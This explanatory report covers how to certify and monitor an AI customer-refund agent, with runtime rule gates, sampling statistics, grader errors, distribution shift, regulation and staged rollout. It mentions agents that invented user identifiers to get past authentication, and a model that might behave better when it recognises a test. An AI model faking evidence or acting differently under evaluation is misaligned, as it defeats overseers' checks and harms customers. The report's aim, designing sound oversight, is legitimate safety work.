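The guarantee depends on how the shop builds the gate. If the agent can also issue store credit or edit the database directly, a gate on the refund tool doesn't cover those actions. The agent must also be unable to supply the evidence the gate checks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found that agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication, so the login system, not the agent, should record that a customer is verified. *VeriGuard* (2025) has a related weakness. It formally verifies a policy's code, but in its experiments a language model fills in the code's inputs,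 and if the model misreads something, a forbidden action can get through.

A gate can also crash. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call when this happens, so a programming error doesn't block legitimate work. A gate that enforces a rule in a certificate should reject the call instead.

### What rules can't express and what they cost

A gate can enforce only what a program can decide from the proposed call and the stored data. It can enforce "no refund exceeds the price paid" but not "return the tablet the customer meant", because both tablets are valid returns. Whether it can reliably enforce the rule that the customer must explicitly agree depends on how the customer answers. A program can check for a click on a confirmation button, but if the customer answers in free text, a model has to interpret the reply and may get it wrong.

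*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter that looks at each message separately can't check rules about a sequence of events. To enforce such rules, a program has to keep a record between steps. For example, a limit of $100 per refund doesn't prevent ten refunds of $90 unless the program adds them up. Since a gate can only block actions, it can't stop an agent from refusing every customer.

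Someone also has to turn the written policy into code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. *NOMOS* (2026) describes several systems that translate policies automatically and then check the result with tests, human review or formal verification. These checks are necessary because, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes, a deterministic rule can be wrong, and code that misstates the policy makes the same mistake in every run.

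Gates can also block legitimate work. Reddy and colleagues found that all 161 blocks by one of their gates were correct, but only 5% of another gate's were. Low percentages like this are common when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the 10,000 refunds an agent proposes each day break a rule, and a gate blocks all of those along with 1% of proper refunds. It would stop 10 violations and about 100 legitimate refunds, so only 9% of its blocks would be correct. The shop could accept this if staff review the blocked cases quickly.

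Sah and colleagues report much larger drawbacks. They had a language model review each action on τ-bench, and it intervened in up to 94% of runs, though their summary describes 94% as the share of non-compliant actions it caught. In most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats this as evidence about enforcement in general, but the reviewer was the same small model as the agent, and after three rejected attempts the program carried out the last one anyway. The study therefore shows the drawbacks of weak supervision, not those of a rule the agent can't break.

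### Combining rules with sampling

The shop can enforce the rules it can state exactly and use sampled runs for everything else. Its certificate might state that no run can refund an unverified customer or pay out more than the purchase price and, with 95% confidence, that the agent leaves the database in the correct state with probability at least 0.90. The tester should keep the gates on during the sampled runs, because a blocked call changes what the agent does next. The gates are deterministic code, so one run per test case is enough to check them.

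If a rule relies on a fallible check, such as a model that decides whether the customer agreed, the risk is

P(violation) = P(agent attempts it) × P(check misses it, given an attempt).

If the agent attempts a violation in 2% of runs and the check misses 1% of those attempts, one run in 5,000 ends in a violation. As with multilevel splitting, estimating the two rates separately takes far fewer runs than counting violations directly. The tester should measure the check's miss rate on attempts the agent actually makes, because a message that misleads the agent may also mislead the check.

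*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* extends this kind of reasoning to a whole system. Its example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, another checks that current conditions are among those the robot is certified for, and a third controls its movements. Each layer has an *assume-guarantee contract*, which guarantees a property with a stated probability as long as an assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

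The paper argues that no single layer can do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. The same is true of refunds, where a policy check that runs before the call can't detect that the payment service is about to time out.

If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

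which is 0.97 if each is 0.99. This holds however the failures are related. If the tester instead measures each layer on runs where the earlier layers kept their guarantees, the exact probability is the product of the three results.

According to the paper, layers built on the same language model may fail together. The bound still holds, because each layer guards against a different danger and a single failure makes the run unsafe. If three layers each fail in 1% of runs, 3% of runs are unsafe when the failures never coincide, but only 1% are when they always do. The bound is therefore too pessimistic when failures coincide, as the paper acknowledges.

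Shared failures are dangerous when one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two reviewers check each refund request, and each misses 10% of forgeries. A forgery succeeds only if both miss it, so 1% succeed if the reviewers' errors are independent, but 10% succeed if the reviewers are copies of one model and miss the same forgeries.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the probability of a violation that hold however correlated such checks are. In this example the limit is 10%, so the certificate could not include any reduction in risk from the second reviewer without evidence that its errors differ from the first's. Using a different model may help, but the three-layer paper points out that leading models share much of their training data and would all read the same plan.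 A gate that looks up the customer's login record doesn't read the forged message.

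## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

Suppose the shop has a certificate that its refund agent sends money to the wrong account in fewer than 0.1% of runs, at 95% confidence. The 95% allows only for bad luck in sampling, so the certified limit may not hold if the model has changed since the test, customers write differently from the simulated ones, or the grader missed wrong refunds. Testers have to check for these problems separately, and any one of them can matter far more than the sampling error.

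### Changes in the agent and links between runs

A certificate applies to one configuration. Tuan and Sanyal propose a cryptographic signature that ties the certificate to the exact code, model version and set of rules, so that changing any of them invalidates it. This works for files the shop controls. If another company hosts the model, the shop can sign only the version name, and the host can change the model under that name without notice.

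The shop can repeat a small test on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. Suppose it runs 100 newly drawn requests every week on an agent that normally fails 5% of them, and investigates whenever ten or more fail. Chance alone triggers an investigation about once in 35 weeks. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, each weekly test has a 55% chance of detecting it. But a test this small would almost never detect a change in the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

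Runs that share a server, a day or a database give less information than the same number of independent runs. If a tester does n runs in batches of m, and results within a batch have correlation ρ, the effective number of runs is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 300 runs in ten batches of 30, a correlation ρ of only 0.05 between runs in the same batch reduces the effective number of independent runs to about 122. Comparing batches gives an estimate of ρ, and spreading the runs over more days and servers reduces the problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* treats two problems as open, which are how to get reliable bounds from dependent data and how to give guarantees that remain useful as conditions drift.

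### Customers who differ from the test

Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. Their example is operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others.

Rewording alone can change a language model's response, as Angell and colleagues found with harmful requests. Rabanser and colleagues measure this sensitivity in agents by dividing the success rate on reworded tasks by the success rate on the originals, with the score capped at 1. Princeton University's results page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which covers the full set of 50 airline tasks, lists 13 agents with scores from 0.77 to 1.00 and a median of 0.89. A typical agent therefore loses about a tenth of its successes when the wording changes. Tool faults and rearranged data have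 less effect, with median scores of 0.98 and 1.00. A tester who writes only one version of each request may overestimate how well the agent will do with real customers.

If only the mix of requests has changed, the tester can recalculate the overall success rate from the rate for each kind of request, without new runs. This doesn't work for kinds of request that the test never included. The three-layer paper borrows a solution from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which a system's guarantees apply. A program checks whether current conditions are inside the domain and, if they aren't, restricts the system or hands over to a person. A shop could certify its agent for single-item returns requested in English and send all other requests to staff. The program that sorts the requests can also make mistakes, so it needs its own test.

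Simulated customers may be too patient, give every detail at once, or never lie about who they are. Li and colleagues checked simulated messages for contradictions and unsupported claims, but a message can pass that check and still be unlike anything a real customer would write. The shop can compare real and simulated conversations on measures such as length and number of objections, or ask people to tell them apart. It can then allow for the remaining difference. If a share d of real conversations is unlike anything the simulator produces, and the failure rate in the rest is at most p, the overall failure rate is at most

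(1 − d)p + d.

With p = 0.1% and d = 2%, the limit is 2.1%, so the unfamiliar conversations account for nearly all of it.

The agent may also behave differently because it is in a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Training might unintentionally teach a language model to follow the rules more carefully when order numbers or names look invented. The certificates for campaigns depended on the related assumption that attempts in deployment are no more likely to succeed than attempts in testing.

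A tester can look for this by running the same requests with and without signs of a test. Another check is *shadow mode*, in which the agent processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent this way at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. A simulated test then revealed the cause, a conversion rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Shadow mode is less informative for a refund agent because the real customer replies to a member of staff, not the agent.

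### How grader errors limit a claim

Of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, 24 are faulty, which shows how unreliable a grader can be. Princeton University lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the problems. If no agent could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be 52%. Four of the 13 agents scored higher, up to 58.8%, so they must have passed some faulty tasks. When the answer key is wrong, an agent may pass by doing the wrong thing.

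Even a small grading error rate can undermine a claim about rare failures. Suppose a grader records failures in 0.1% of runs, and the tester knows only that it grades at most 1% of runs incorrectly. If it missed failures in 1% of runs, the true failure rate is 1.1%. If it missed none and every failure it recorded was a mistake, the true rate is zero. More runs with the same grader can't narrow this range.

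A tester who knows what kinds of error the grader makes can do better. If it wrongly flags a share f of good runs and misses a share m of bad ones, then

observed failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f,

and so

p = (observed failure rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of runs, and the grader misses 1% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The grader then flags about 1.1% of all runs, and most of those flags are false alarms. The tester can correct for this only by knowing very precisely what share of good runs the grader flags. If it wrongly flagged 100 of 10,000 runs known to be good, the 95% interval for that share is about 0.8% to 1.2%, and the agent's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%.

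It is better to have people review every flagged run. In a test of 10,000 runs, they would review about 110 and confirm about ten real failures. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the other 9,890 runs. If reviewers check 299 of these at random and find no failure, they can conclude only that fewer than 1% contain one. Reducing that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 reviews with no failure found, as many runs as certifying the agent with a perfect grader would take. For failures this rare, a program that compares every refund with the original payment record is far more practical.

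Testers can also check a whole test by planting known faults in the agent. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults, such as a wrong legal threshold, and compared four ways of having a language model write test scenarios. In their main experiment, the scenarios exposed an average of 40% to 57% of the faults, depending on the method. An agent could pass every scenario in such a test and still have a serious fault.

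### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Aviation regulators in the United States aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this figure is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to confirm the reliability that life-critical software needs. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed.

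| Copies running at once | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

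They also derive a simple rule for an observer with no prior knowledge. After a time t₀ without a failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires first observing a billion failure-free hours.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough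 to test those rates.

Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing in their example takes 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. They doubt this would help much in aviation, where flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. They also note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

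A refund agent is closer to the exception, because the shop can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Cost and grading constrain the test more than time does. At ten cents a run, the three million clean runs that support a failure limit of one in a million would cost $300,000. A limit of one in a billion would cost $300 million and require a grader that almost never misses a failure.

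### Combining a test with earlier evidence

These calculations ignore anything known about the system before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian statistics to include what engineers already know. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a statement like "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". It then finds the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

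For n miles without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the confidence before the test and p is larger than ε. In the least favourable case, the failure rate is either exactly ε or just above p, and clean miles gradually make the worse possibility less plausible.

Suppose the developers of a self-driving car aimed to make it 100 times safer than human drivers. If they are 90% confident that they succeeded, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they are only 10% confident that they succeeded, they need 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million. The conservative method also requires many more miles when there are failures. In an example with 43 deaths, it required about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion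 for the classical method.

The same formula applies to the refund agent. Suppose a rule check makes the shop 90% confident that wrong refunds happen at most once in 100,000 runs. The shop then needs about 750 clean runs, instead of the usual 2,995, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If its prior confidence were 10%, it would need about 5,200. Like any Bayesian result, the 95% depends on what the shop believed before the runs.

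The main question is what justifies the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n earlier products from the same process all met their target, an observer who knows nothing else should expect the next one to do so with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier rule checks that all met their target would therefore justify 90%. But the shop would need about 300,000 failure-free runs of each check to know that its failure rate was below one in 100,000. One of Zhao's co-authors acknowledged in December 2025, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

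Even a little doubt about the earlier evidence can dominate the result. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which engineers have proved a failure probability of one in 10 million but have a 10% doubt about the proof, and the probability would be 1% if the proof were wrong. The figure they should believe is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

A rule that supposedly holds on every run can still be broken if the check that enforces it fails. If a shop is 99% sure that its rule check works, and its agent would otherwise make wrong refunds in 1% of runs, the probability of a wrong refund on any given run is one in 10,000. The shop can reduce this risk by testing the check, or by setting a separate daily limit on refunds in case the check fails.

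### Laws and certification schemes

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't set a success rate, confidence level or number of runs. An amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The high-risk categories include hiring and credit scoring, so they probably don't cover an ordinary refund agent. Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, treats AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and requires compliance by September 2027, according to Tuan and Sanyal.

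In the United States, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on a wider population. This helps buyers see what a score covers, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The agency's Agent Standards Initiative, from February 2026, concerns identity, security and interoperability. Tuan and Sanyal report that enterprise agents have no equivalent of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which has five levels of rigour.

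Their own proposed certificate approves an agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios, requires human review between 80% and 95%, and rejects anything lower. But the decision depends only on the observed pass rate, so 19 passes out of 20 count the same as 1,900 out of 2,000. The test suites in their study had 30 scenarios each, so an agent that passed 29 would be approved, although the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 85%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would be approved about 18% of the time.

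The scheme would be much stronger if the 95% mark applied to the lower confidence bound, because an agent would then need at least 59 runs without a failure. The proposal also requires the scenarios to cover 95% of the applicable regulations, but in the main experiment the best method covered only 48.3% of a checklist of 125 requirements.

### Monitoring and re-testing

Once the agent is in use, the shop can grade a random sample of real conversations and compare the results with the certificate. Complaints are biased evidence, because a customer wrongly denied a refund will probably write in, while a fraudster who gets someone else's money won't. Reconciling payments with orders every day can reveal wrong refunds that nobody reports.

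Some errors don't appear in the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, if the agent refuses a refund and the customer gives up, someone has to review the case to find out whether the request was valid. The paper also shows that records which don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The shop should therefore count wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately.

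The table suggests responses to events that can invalidate a certificate.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or tool | Repeat the test, with fewer runs if there is good reason to carry over earlier evidence |
| New or changed rule check | Test the check directly, then sample runs with it switched on |
| Different mix of familiar requests | Recalculate the success rate, and add runs for categories that have grown |
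| New kind of request | Send it to staff until the agent has passed a test on it |
| Unusual result in the weekly test | Look for a cause, and run a larger test if the problem persists |
| Serious failure | Suspend the action concerned, then repair and re-test |
| Expiry date | Repeat the test on recent requests |

A repair also changes the software, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad one can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the software. If a developer edits the refund agent's prompt to stop one error, the clean runs from before the edit don't show that the new version is safe.

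Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from an old version still counts for a new one. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. How many more miles the new version must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
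|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The old version's calculation included 90% confidence in its design, while the new one's uses only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old. An assessor with good independent evidence about the new design may do better to start a new calculation from that evidence.

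A move to a new environment raises the same problem. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car has completed 200 scenarios in a new area without a failure, and the assessor is 90% confident that the area is no more dangerous than the old one. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises confidence in the car's safety only from 84.4% to 89.9%. A shop that opens in another country should also expect its old test results to be of limited use.

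### Expanding use in stages

Aircraft enter service with far less flight testing than it would take to demonstrate their lifetime reliability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of about 1,000 test flights for a type that may eventually make 100 million or more. The argument for certifying it anyway is that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then support confidence in the next period, when the fleet is larger. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this practice into a method for keeping risk acceptable while evidence builds up.

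Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a refund agent with 3,000 clean test runs and no other evidence has a 3,000/13,000, or 23%, chance of handling the next 10,000 real requests without a wrong refund. For the next 300 requests, the chance is 91%. The shop could therefore start with 300 requests and increase the number by a tenth at each stage, which keeps the chance of a clean stage at 91%.

Expanding in stages lets the shop stop after one or a few wrong refunds instead of discovering a whole day's worth at once, though the chance of getting through all 10,000 requests without a failure is still 23%. Stages help only if the shop detects failures before it expands, so each stage should last long enough for customers to check their statements and staff to reconcile the payments.

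The shop can also limit the damage from each failure, for example by starting with a low cap on refunds. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards, and they require more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level. If staff approve every refund at first, a wrong proposal provides evidence without costing money, as long as the staff notice it. The shop can test whether they do by inserting a few wrong proposals. Once the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, a month without a wrong refund supports an upper limit of one wrong refund per 100,000 requests at 95% confidence, provided that the configuration hasn't changed and the records would have revealed a wrong refund.
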